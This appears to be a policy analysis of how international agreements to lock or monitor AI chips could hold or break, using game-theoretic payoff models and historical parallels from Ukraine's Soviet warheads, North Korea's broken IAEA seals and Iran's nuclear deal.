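Here C is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and q is the state's chance of losing if both sides pause. W is the share of the prize that the loser forfeits, s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a state pauses when, roughly, C ≥ 5.18q − 1. For a leader with a 5 per cent chance of losing,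 the right side is negative, so it pauses however mild the catastrophe. The laggard, with a 95 per cent chance of losing, races unless a catastrophe would be at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The two models differ over what the leader gives up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a joint pause does not end the contest, and the leader still wins 95 per cent of the time, but more slowly and safely. In Aarne and Petrie's, keeping the agreement means giving up victory. The leader would therefore be far less tempted to break a lock that only slowed it down than one that required it to give up dominance.

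A promise not to use a lead against rivals falls somewhere between the two. Aarne and Petrie distinguish "balance of power guarantees", which stop any state from getting too far ahead, from "sovereignty guarantees", under which the leader keeps its lead but promises not to threaten other states' security. They expect leaders to strongly prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of the benefits of AI. Lagging states may prefer to demand a balance of power early, because they will have less leverage later if the leader pulls away.

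### Why enforced locks can be less stable than monitoring

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that the chips enforce would often be less stable than one that relies only on monitoring. Under monitoring alone, all the chips can still do unrestricted work. A state that catches its rival cheating can join the race the same day, so the rival gains little by starting first.

Under an enforced ruleset, a cheat that has secretly found a way round the locks can use its own chips freely, while the victim's chips still block the forbidden work. To change their rules, the victim may need the cheat's signature, which the cheat will withhold. The victim then has to find its own way round the locks or wait for its factories to make unlocked chips, while the cheat builds up a lead. The cheat could also refuse to sign the next version of the rules, so that the victim's chips shut down when the current version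 expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback set of rules that would always allow small clusters of chips and approved models to run. This might keep hospitals and banks working, but it would not let the victim compete with the cheat again.

In the model, this problem raises P(W|D), the cheat's chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 0.6 under a monitoring agreement and 0.8 under an enforced one, where the victim's chips are locked. With the usual example values, cheating is then worth 0.81 under monitoring and 1.08 under enforcement. The difference would be smaller if the cheat had to unlock its chips one by one, and larger if it had found a software flaw that unlocked the whole fleet. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to major states.

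If a verification-only agreement collapses, every participant can immediately turn its unrestricted chips to the work it had agreed to avoid. The resulting race might be faster and more reckless than one that began gradually. In the model, this greater danger makes cheating less attractive and the agreement more stable. If P(doom) rises from 0.1 to 0.25, the value of cheating to an evenly matched state falls from 0.675 to about 0.56.

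Aarne and Petrie do identify one case that favours enforced rules. If a state could do something decisive during a brief violation, before anyone had time to respond, monitoring alone would be unstable and dangerous. They reason that under nearly real-time monitoring the state might have to finish within hours, and in April 2025 they did not find it particularly plausible that a state could do so. AI has advanced a lot since then, so their judgement needs checking against later estimates of how quickly a violation could give a state a decisive advantage. Their judgement also assumes that the victim can respond almost as fast as it can detect the violation. A state with plenty of unrestricted chips might manage that, but one that relied on sanctions could not.

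### When only the leader's chips are locked

If the leader locks its own chips and gives a rival the key, the rival's chips stay free. The leader then has no locked rival to exploit and no signature to withhold. If it breaks the locks, it regains at most the position it would have had in an open race, minus the time spent breaking them. A one-sided lock therefore avoids the problem that makes enforced rulesets unstable. But it does not reduce an advantage the leader already had, so breaking the lock may still be worth 1.28 to a leader whose chance of winning an open race is 0.95.

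Locking its chips makes the leader vulnerable, because its rival could stop signing licences and race ahead while the leader's engineers worked to break the locks. At first the rival has little reason to try this. Even if the move raised its chance of winning from 0.05 to 0.3, its expected payoff would be only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.41, compared with 1 under the agreement. As the rival catches up, the move becomes more tempting, and the leader has more reason to prepare a secret way out. A one-sided lock therefore seems best suited to a period when the leader is well ahead but not yet dominant. As the gap closed, a sensible agreement would loosen the lock or extend it to the rival's chips.

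Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make the secure enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a design the other could not defeat. For a one-sided lock, the rival would make the enclosures for the leader's chips. Aarne and Petrie would not have a rival make the processor inside, because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the owner's chips in ways the owner never accepted.

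### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie call their model simplistic, partly because it treats defection as all or nothing and assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement. Real states would face many ambiguous cases, such as a refused inspection or some private research into breaking the locks. An agreement might survive a small violation if the violator had gained little and then accepted more intrusive inspections. But the discovery of one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

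The model also treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would rather submit to a rival state than see AI destroy their country. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of zero and the other example values stay the same, the threshold for P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to about 0.68, because a failed gamble leaves the cheat less badly off. The change hardly matters for the leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning, because that leader seldom loses. Its value for breaking the agreement rises only from 1.28 to 1.30.

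Another limitation, which matters more for a dominant leader, is that the model holds P(doom) fixed, so when the risk is high enough, no chance of winning makes cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, because a state that is nearly certain to win could give up part of its lead for a safer race. They do not think this affects the cases that interest them most, but a leader far enough ahead to break its locks openly could slow down and still be likely to win. If P(doom) is 0.4, breaking the agreement at full speed is worth 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.86, and the leader keeps the agreement. If it can halve the risk by proceeding more carefully, while reducing its chance of winning to 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08, and it breaks it. A risk of 0.30 in a full-speed race may therefore not restrain such a leader.

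## Ukraine's inherited warheads, whose launch codes stayed in Moscow

The closest historical parallel to a foreign-held key is the nuclear arsenal Ukraine inherited when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, then the third-largest in the world. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 shorter-range "tactical" weapons. The authority to fire them stayed in Moscow with Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics.

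Ukraine formally had a say in the use of the weapons. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes an agreement under which the Russian president would decide on nuclear use "in agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other three republics with strategic weapons. These leaders asked for a key of their own but never got one. The Moscow Times' *Russia Anxious to Take Over Nuclear Arsenal* reports an interview in which Shaposhnikov all but admitted that the Commonwealth's control was a fiction.

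### How the locks worked

A permissive action link is a coded switch that blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The term is American, but the Soviet Union fitted similar devices, and SIPRI's report says that experts believed they covered all its strategic weapons. Crews of land-based missiles did not normally have the codes. They had to wait for a preliminary command from the top leadership and then for further codes that physically unblocked the missiles. The key had 12 digits, and the system locked the crew out after three wrong tries.

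The lock also served as an alarm. Any unauthorised attempt at a launch control centre automatically alerted a command post near Moscow, which could then deactivate the missiles. In storage bunkers, each weapon reportedly sat on a sensor that signalled central command if anybody moved it improperly.

Some of the launch codes were in Ukraine. According to an official history by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, the preplanned launch codes stayed in the rocket army's underground command centres there. Moscow kept the authority to launch and, apparently, the codes that made those in Ukraine usable.

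The Ukrainians also knew a lot about the locks. A factory in Kharkiv called Monolith had made them for Soviet ballistic missiles, although the design centre was in St Petersburg. In *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, Hands (1993) doubted that the locks were as good as Soviet officials had told the US Senate, and thought they were probably electromagnetic rather than electronic. This is weak evidence, because Hands was a novelist relying on unnamed Russian and Ukrainian officers. But the Soviet military had an obvious reason to exaggerate the strength of its locks in 1991, when foreigners were worried about who controlled the weapons.

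### How long Ukraine would have needed

Contemporary estimates of how long Ukraine would need to gain control of the weapons ranged from a few months to a year and a half. In *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993), Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, thought Ukraine might be able to get round the locks and aim the missiles at Moscow "within several months" if Russia did not interfere. Senior Russian officers told Time magazine that Ukraine was already trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They were most concerned about the bombers' cruise missiles and gravity bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023), reporting archival research by George Bogden of Columbia Law School, gives Western analysts' estimate of 12 to 18 months to break the codes and gain complete operational control. Hands thought 46 of the missiles could be ready by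 the autumn of 1993, a few months after the article appeared.

These estimates cover different tasks, and deciphering a code is less work than building a force that can hit a chosen city on order. The people making them also had different interests. Russian officers wanted the United States to press Ukraine harder, so they had reason to make the danger look close. Ukrainian General Volodymyr Tolubko, who ran a military university in Kharkiv with 640 scientists, was campaigning to keep the weapons. *Zealot for the bomb defends Ukraine* (Higgins, 1993) reports that he said in June 1993 that his scientists could solve any complex technical task, but he gave no date and would not comment on whether they had started. About two weeks later, Budjeryn found, he sent Ukraine's leaders a memorandum conceding that a deterrent would require close cooperation with Russia, because Ukraine had neither the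 time nor the money to develop one alone.

SIPRI's report was much more pessimistic than Blair about whether Ukraine could use the weapons once it got past the locks. Aiming the missiles required exact target coordinates and gravity maps of the earth, which come from satellite data that Ukraine had no access to. The 46 SS-24 missiles were built in Ukraine but could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres, so Moscow was too near. The 130 SS-19s could have reached Moscow, but they were built in Russia and ran on a toxic, volatile liquid fuel, and Ukraine could not maintain them properly. The cruise missiles had simpler locks, but their targeting and guidance information had been removed. The remaining option was to turn the warheads into gravity bombs, which SIPRI's report presents as a roundabout route for a country that had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

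Blair and the SIPRI report therefore disagree about whether Ukraine could have retargeted the missiles, but neither treats the lock as the hardest part of the job.

### Taking control in the open

Ukraine began by taking over the people around the weapons. Its parliament, the Rada, claimed all Soviet military units and property on Ukrainian soil soon after declaring independence in August 1991. In December, President Leonid Kravchuk promised to send the tactical weapons to Russia by mid-1992 and to eliminate the strategic ones by the end of 1994. He suspended the tactical transfers in late February 1992, and on 12 March he explained publicly that he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying the warheads.

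In April he ordered the defence ministry to take "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which meant running everything except launch command. A new Centre for Administrative Control oversaw the units, whose members began to swear allegiance to Ukraine. According to Budjeryn, the bomber crews took the oath in mid-1992 and the guards at the main warhead depots in mid-1993. The top missile commanders stayed under the old Soviet oath until early 1994. Yuri Dubinin, a Russian negotiator, writes more starkly in Russia in Global Affairs that Ukraine simply absorbed the strategic units into its army in April 1992.

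Kravchuk's government also wanted a "blocking button" to veto a Russian launch from Ukrainian soil. At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council on 2 April 1992, the head of a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. A veto would not have let Ukraine fire anything, but Higgins explains that it worried both Washington and Moscow because Ukrainian engineers would have had to tamper with the locks to block a launch, and that would have brought them close to being able to launch the missiles themselves. Russia would have had trouble telling whether Ukraine was building a veto or trying to gain the ability to launch.

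Moscow and Washington learned of most of this because Ukraine announced it. Kravchuk sent a telegram about the April decree to the other Commonwealth states, and the Rada passed public resolutions. In a December 1992 memorandum to Western embassies, the Ukrainian foreign ministry claimed ownership of all the warheads' components but said Ukraine had refrained from seeking control over the explosive devices. Russia also had its own sources. In the first months of independence, some military chains of command in Ukraine still led directly to Moscow, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Russian engineers also serviced the missiles until Ukraine stopped letting them in.

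The evidence of actual lock-breaking is much weaker. Hands reports that Russian military sources told the New York Times in November 1992 that a secret institute in Kharkiv was working on a bypass. The sources may have been right, but Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine's leaders ever seriously considered a long-term deterrent, and the sources had a motive to make the claim whether or not it was true. The alarm near Moscow could not settle whether such work was under way, because it covered missiles and storage bunkers, and engineers could study spare locks in a Kharkiv workshop without touching either.

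Russian officers warned in response that any attempt to interfere with the command systems of strategic troops abroad would be a direct military threat to Russia, as the Federation of American Scientists records. American officials were calmer about Ukraine's motives. Budjeryn cites a March 1992 Defense Intelligence Agency cable to support the view that Kravchuk had halted the transfers of tactical weapons to gain leverage and did not mean to keep them. The transfers resumed in April, after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukraine verify the dismantling, and finished on time. Even so, an American diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Making the World a Safer Place* (2014) remembered officials seriously discussing scenarios of war between Russia and Ukraine, though they thought most of them unrealistic. Washington wanted the warheads in Russia, even though Russia could then aim them at the United States.

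### What the 1994 settlement exchanged

In May 1992 Ukraine agreed, in the Lisbon Protocol, to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. The Rada then refused to ratify this pledge without compensation and security guarantees. A summit at Massandra in Crimea in September 1993 failed because the Russian draft required Ukraine to hand over "all" its warheads, while Ukraine meant to leave out those on the 46 SS-24s. The United States joined the talks as a mediator and also passed information between the two sides. In a letter of 7 December 1993, listed in a chronology published by the National Security Archive, President Clinton told Yeltsin what Ukraine had reported to an American delegation.

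The three presidents signed a deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling. Within ten months, it would send at least 200 and remove the warheads from all its SS-24s. In return, Russia would supply fuel worth an estimated $1 billion for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would cover the cost through its purchases of uranium from Russian weapons. In March, Clinton doubled American aid to $700 million, split equally between disarmament and economic reform.

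Ukraine insisted on receiving the fuel at the same pace as it gave up the warheads. By late 1994 it had sent 360 warheads in four trainloads, and Russia had delivered 100 tonnes of fuel. If either side had stopped, the other could have stopped too and lost only the latest instalment.

Nobody could deliver Ukraine's security in stages. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised not to use or threaten force against Ukraine's territorial integrity, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. The promises repeated earlier commitments, and the United States refused to go further. The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996. Russia's seizure of Crimea in March 2014 triggered the duty to consult for the first time, and in February 2022 Russia began a full-scale invasion. Ukraine faced the commitment problem from the other side, because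 it had given up its bargaining asset in return for a stronger neighbour's promise.

### Why Ukraine gave up the warheads

Ukraine could eventually have broken the lock, according to all of the estimates, so the lock more plausibly worked by delaying Ukraine long enough for other pressures to take effect. Suppose Russia had needed 30 days to notice the tampering, and governments another 60 to agree on a response. The response would then have had about 90 days to work on the Russian officers' lower estimate of six months, and about 15 months on the Western analysts' upper estimate. Sanctions might not have worked in 90 days, but an attack on the silos would have. Blair's condition that Russia acquiesce was therefore a major one.

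However, since Ukraine apparently never tried to break the locks on its missiles, nobody can show that fear of being caught stopped it. Budjeryn's history offers several other reasons.

- *Maintenance.* Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads. Volodymyr Horbulin, national security adviser to Leonid Kuchma, who succeeded Kravchuk in July 1994, later recalled that the main obstacle to keeping the weapons was the lack of money and time to make the arsenal independent of Russia. Kuchma had run the factory that built the SS-24s and had argued as prime minister for keeping them, so he and his advisers probably understood the difficulty well.
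- *Aid.* Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most influence. SIPRI's report credits part of the change of mind in Kyiv to a decision in 1993 to let disarmament aid flow before Ukraine had ratified anything.
- *Security assurances.* Ukrainian leaders knew that the Budapest promises were inadequate. The promises helped Kuchma win the vote in the Rada, which approved the NPT by 301 to 8, but they can hardly have persuaded him that Ukraine was safe.
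- *Isolation.* In February 1993 the foreign ministry warned that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine a violator of the non-proliferation regime. That July it predicted isolation and sanctions. Budjeryn gives the NPT more weight than earlier writers had, because it left Ukraine no legitimate status between nuclear and non-nuclear.

Budjeryn does not identify one decisive cause for Ukraine giving up the warheads, and several of the causes involve the lock. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped write Ukraine's declaration of sovereignty, argued that a nuclear force tied to Russian technology and controls would prevent full independence. By this reasoning, the lock made the weapons less attractive even to Ukrainians who feared Russia, because using them legitimately would have required an alliance with the state they wanted to deter.

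Moscow also controlled the missiles in Belarus and Kazakhstan, which makes the two countries a useful comparison. Belarus voted to join the NPT in February 1993 without first asking for compensation or guarantees, and the speaker of its parliament told members that Belarus could not use the weapons because it did not control them. Kazakhstan had no missile industry and could hardly have retargeted its missiles. It waited until December 1993 to join, partly to make sure it got whatever Ukraine got. Ukraine, which had the best chance of breaking the locks, held out longest and secured the most compensation. This suggests that the mere possibility of a breach gave Ukraine some leverage, although it also had the most reason to fear Russia and might have bargained hard anyway.

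The case fits the idea of a lock as a tripwire better than as a barrier, but it is not a clean test of either. Not everyone considers the outcome a success. According to Euromaidan Press's account of Bogden's research, American pressure on Ukraine was a mistake, given the risk of a Russian invasion. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, argues that the arsenal was a liability for Ukraine and had little military use.

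### A weak custodian and a strong key-holder

Ukraine, which had custody of the warheads, was far weaker than Russia, which had the codes. Russia had most of the Soviet arsenal and supplied Ukraine with oil and nuclear fuel, and the United States, the strongest country in the world, was on Russia's side. This made the threat of a response believable. If a leading AI state gave a rival the key to its chips, the leading state would be the stronger of the two, and might grow stronger still while the rival decided what to do. Even 15 months' warning would be of little use to a rival that had no means of hurting the leading state.

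An unlocked AI chip would probably also be usable sooner than an unlocked Soviet missile, because it could go straight to work in a data centre its owner already ran, while the missile still needed new targets and Russian maintenance. Russia had designed the locks, wired them to its own command post and at first still had officers and engineers on the sites. A rival holding the key to a leading state's chips would have none of these advantages unless the leading state granted them.

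Locks on AI chips would raise almost the same difficulty as the Kharkiv institute did. A leading state could describe laboratory work on its locks as security testing, and its rivals would have to decide how seriously to take a rumour, as Moscow had to.

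## Broken nuclear seals in North Korea and Iran

In December 2002, North Korean officials cut the seals on a reactor while foreign inspectors were at the site, so the breach was obvious, whereas Moscow could only guess what engineers in Kharkiv were doing to its locks. The seals belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's safeguards reveal tampering but do little to prevent it.

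A traditional IAEA seal is a loop of wire threaded through a latch or valve, with its ends inside a small metal cap. Wire cutters will open it, but each cap has unique markings inside, so it is hard to replace with a copy unnoticed. Cameras also film the equipment between visits. The seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Once inspectors have measured a store of uranium or plutonium, an intact seal and an unbroken recording let them assume that nobody has touched it. If the record has a gap, they must find and measure the material again, which may be impossible if somebody has moved it.

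### North Korea ends its freeze

In 1994 North Korea promised the United States that it would freeze, and eventually dismantle, a small reactor and the surrounding plants at Nyongbyon. In return the United States would arrange for modern power reactors and, in the meantime, shipments of heavy fuel oil. The IAEA kept inspectors at the site from then on, and IAEA staff later said that 15 cameras had monitored the frozen plants round the clock.

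The seals covered only what North Korea had declared. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a separate programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The international consortium building the new reactors then suspended the oil shipments, starting with December's. North Korea gave the suspension as its reason for lifting the freeze, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The dates below come from the fact sheet and from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, sent to member governments on 30 December.

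| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces the end of the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras |
| 21 December | It cuts most of the seals at the reactor and disrupts the cameras |
| 22 December | It cuts all the seals at the pond that holds over 8,000 spent fuel rods |
| 23–24 December | It does the same at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant |
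| 27 December | It orders the inspectors to leave; the last two go on 31 December |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls on North Korea to cooperate |
| 11 January | North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT takes effect, by its own account |
| 12 February | The board refers the matter to the UN Security Council |
| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear weapon |

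(The fact sheet puts the first cutting on 22 December, but the report written at the time has the 21st.)

The breach was very easy to detect. North Korea had given nine days' notice and invited the inspectors to collect their equipment, and the inspectors told ElBaradei about the first cut seals on the day they were cut. It was also clear who was responsible, because North Korea's state news agency announced the removal, as Dawn reported. D and A were therefore both close to zero in the sum for usable warning.

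North Korea denied that it had broken any obligation to the IAEA. It argued that the freeze was between itself and the United States, and that it needed the reactor for electricity. The IAEA answered that North Korea's separate safeguards agreement under the NPT still required seals and cameras. A state that openly breaks its chip locks could also try to justify doing so, for instance by claiming an emergency or an earlier breach by the key-holder. Its rivals would know what it had done but might still spend weeks arguing over whether it had the right to do so.

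How long governments had to respond depends on what they were trying to prevent. The nuclear test came three years and nine months after the first seal was cut, but there may have been far less time to stop North Korea from extracting the plutonium in its spent fuel rods, because the extraction plant was at the same site. Joe Biden, then the outgoing chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, estimated that once extraction began North Korea could build four or five additional weapons "within months", the Southeast Missourian reported. Separated plutonium is also much easier to hide than a reactor, and no inspectors were left to see when extraction started. The Security Council expressed concern 109 days after the first seal was cut, when much of the time for preventing extraction may already have passed.

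### Why none of the responses worked

The United States and its partners had stopped oil shipments to North Korea over its enrichment programme before it broke any seals. This was one of their easiest penalties, and they could no longer threaten to use it over the seals. They could still cancel the new reactors, but those were years away (the first key components were due in mid-2005).

Talks were slow to begin. The Independent reported that the White House demanded that North Korea reverse course and refused to be blackmailed into talks by "threats or broken commitments". The White House was also preparing for a possible war in Iraq and wanted a diplomatic solution in Korea. An attack on Nyongbyon would have been very dangerous, because American officials thought North Korea might already have several warheads, and its artillery could reach Seoul.

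The Security Council could have imposed sanctions, but any of its five permanent members, including China, could have vetoed them. China instead took a leading part in the six-party talks, which also included the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In a joint statement from the talks in September 2005, North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. It tested a weapon about a year later. The Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until five days after the test.

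The seals then failed a second time. North Korea shut down five facilities in July 2007 under a new agreement, and inspectors resealed them. In September 2008 the IAEA removed the seals from the reprocessing plant at North Korea's request. The inspectors left in April 2009.

If we count the time until its nuclear test, North Korea gave its rivals far more usable warning than chip locks would give under most forecasts. But this calculation assumes that somebody is willing to respond.

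### A year's warning by design

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to set in advance how much warning the deal would give. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), was between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and their goal was a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official at the time, later explained that a year was meant to leave time for an international response. An earlier report by the same service puts Iran's breakout time in 2013 at two to three months.

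Breakout time depends largely on how much enrichment capacity a country has and how much partly enriched uranium it can start from. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 26 at 3.67 per cent enrichment, four at 20 per cent, and less than one at 60 per cent. Most of the work therefore comes early. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

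The deal that the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed limited both quantities. Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, and to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process) enriched to that level.

Monitoring was meant to reveal quickly if Iran exceeded these limits. Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment site at Natanz. Electronic seals reported remotely when they were opened, so inspectors did not have to visit to find out. Monitors on the pipes measured how enriched the gas was, and cameras watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Before and after the deal took effect, American and IAEA officials were confident they would detect a breakout.

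The surplus centrifuges went into a hall at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran kept them and could take them out again, but not without being seen. Iran had to go further at Arak, where it removed the core vessel from an unfinished reactor and filled the openings with concrete so that the vessel could never be used in a reactor again. The monitored centrifuges resemble chips with a breakable lock, while the concrete-filled vessel is closer to what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

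The deal also made the response partly automatic. A country that suspected Iran of a violation could notify the Security Council after a dispute process, which lasted up to 35 days unless the parties extended it. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions would return. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, whereas a veto could block sanctions on North Korea.

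If Iran had begun a breakout from within the limits and inspectors had needed a week to confirm it, sanctions would have returned after 72 days, including 35 for the dispute and 30 for the Council. That would have left 293 days for the sanctions to hurt Iran or for governments to organise a stronger response.

The one-year figure was a limited measure of danger. It assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although American officials had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. It also covered only the uranium. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that designing and building the rest of a weapon would also take about a year, though Iran could do this while enriching the uranium. One State Department official acknowledged that the figure had been useful for "selling it politically".

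### Six years of open breaches

The United States left the deal first. President Trump announced the withdrawal in May 2018, and American sanctions returned later that year. The IAEA was still verifying Iran's commitments under the agreed procedures. Exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran began to drop those commitments one at a time, and by July 2019 inspectors were reporting activities beyond the deal's limits.

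On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It no longer let inspectors into the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and it ended the wider access that had helped them look for undeclared sites. The older safeguards agreement remained in force, so inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants. An attempt to restore monitoring that September soon broke down over a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran had gone back on an agreement to let inspectors in, according to The Jerusalem Post.

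In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the deal had added. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and could never restore it. A country can hide spare centrifuges in an ordinary building, so this gap made any later estimate of what Iran could do in secret less reliable.

American estimates of breakout time fell from months to days:

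| When | Time to make enough material for one bomb | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 2–3 months | US government |
| Under the deal | About 1 year | US government |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department official |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, Defense Department |
| March 2023 | 10–15 days | General Mark Milley |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

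The Express Tribune reported Kahl's estimate, and the others come from a Congressional Research Service report and its earlier versions. The small differences after 2022 probably mean little. By then, the deal's process for restoring UN sanctions allowed 65 days, more than nine times the week Iran might need for breakout.

State Department officials expected that returning to the deal would not restore the full year of breakout time, even if Iran obeyed every limit again, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. Limits on AI chips would lose value in the same way if researchers found ways to train powerful systems with less computing. A leader could then get more from the chips it is allowed to use, and T would shrink even with every lock intact.

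Iran's step-by-step approach made a forceful response harder to justify, because no single step was obviously worth a war. Each breach was public and many were reversible, so other governments had a reason to keep negotiating. The United States had also restored its own sanctions before the first breach, which left it with less to threaten. Britain, France and Germany did not start the procedure for restoring UN sanctions until August 2025, more than six years after the first breach and two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran.

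### Force, and the loss of the inspectors

By June 2025 Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed, about four times the number the deal had allowed it to use. The IAEA estimated its enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, nearly 50 times the limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent. According to American intelligence, Iran was not building a weapon at the time.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mainly for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the bombing stopped on 24 June.

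No broken seal triggered the attack that week. Inspectors had been in the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June and in a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The attack followed years of growth in Iran's nuclear capability, and its timing depended on decisions by the Israeli and US governments that inspection reports alone cannot explain.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attack began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. Iran then suspended cooperation by law. Before the attack, the IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but it has since been unable to confirm the amount or location of any of it.

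Later attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against the country. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how analysts then relied on commercial satellite images. In early February 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its more highly enriched uranium. The traffic could mean that Iran was moving the uranium or only clearing rubble, and a camera and a seal inside might have shown which.

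The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect American–Iranian talks. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end its sanctions. They gave themselves 60 days, with a possible extension, to negotiate a final deal. But fighting resumed within two weeks of the announcement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

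By early December the United States and Iran still had no final deal. On 12 November Trump had declared that the United States did not need one, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports. The next day the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

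Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the attacks on Iran for the gap in monitoring and argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The argument is partly right, since the bombing stopped the inspections in June 2025. But Iran had removed many of the cameras three years earlier, and Murphy reports that the Western powers see no technical reason why inspectors cannot return.

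It is hard to judge whether force worked. The American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment, so the strikes may have delayed its nuclear programme by years. However, they left behind the uranium that had taken the most work to enrich, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where it is. An attack on a leading state's data centres could similarly destroy the chips but miss the trained AI systems, which are easier to copy and hide than uranium.

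### Seals, limits and the will to respond

The seals and cameras showed governments what the two countries were doing and proved who was doing it, but gave them very little time to respond. Governments had a year of warning with Iran because of the limits on its centrifuges and uranium, and they lost it as Iran exceeded those limits. North Korea kept its spent fuel in a pond at the same site as its reprocessing plant, and the seals were the only barrier the freeze had put between them. A tamper-evident seal on an AI chip would likewise reveal a breach without slowing it, unless each chip also took a long time to unlock.

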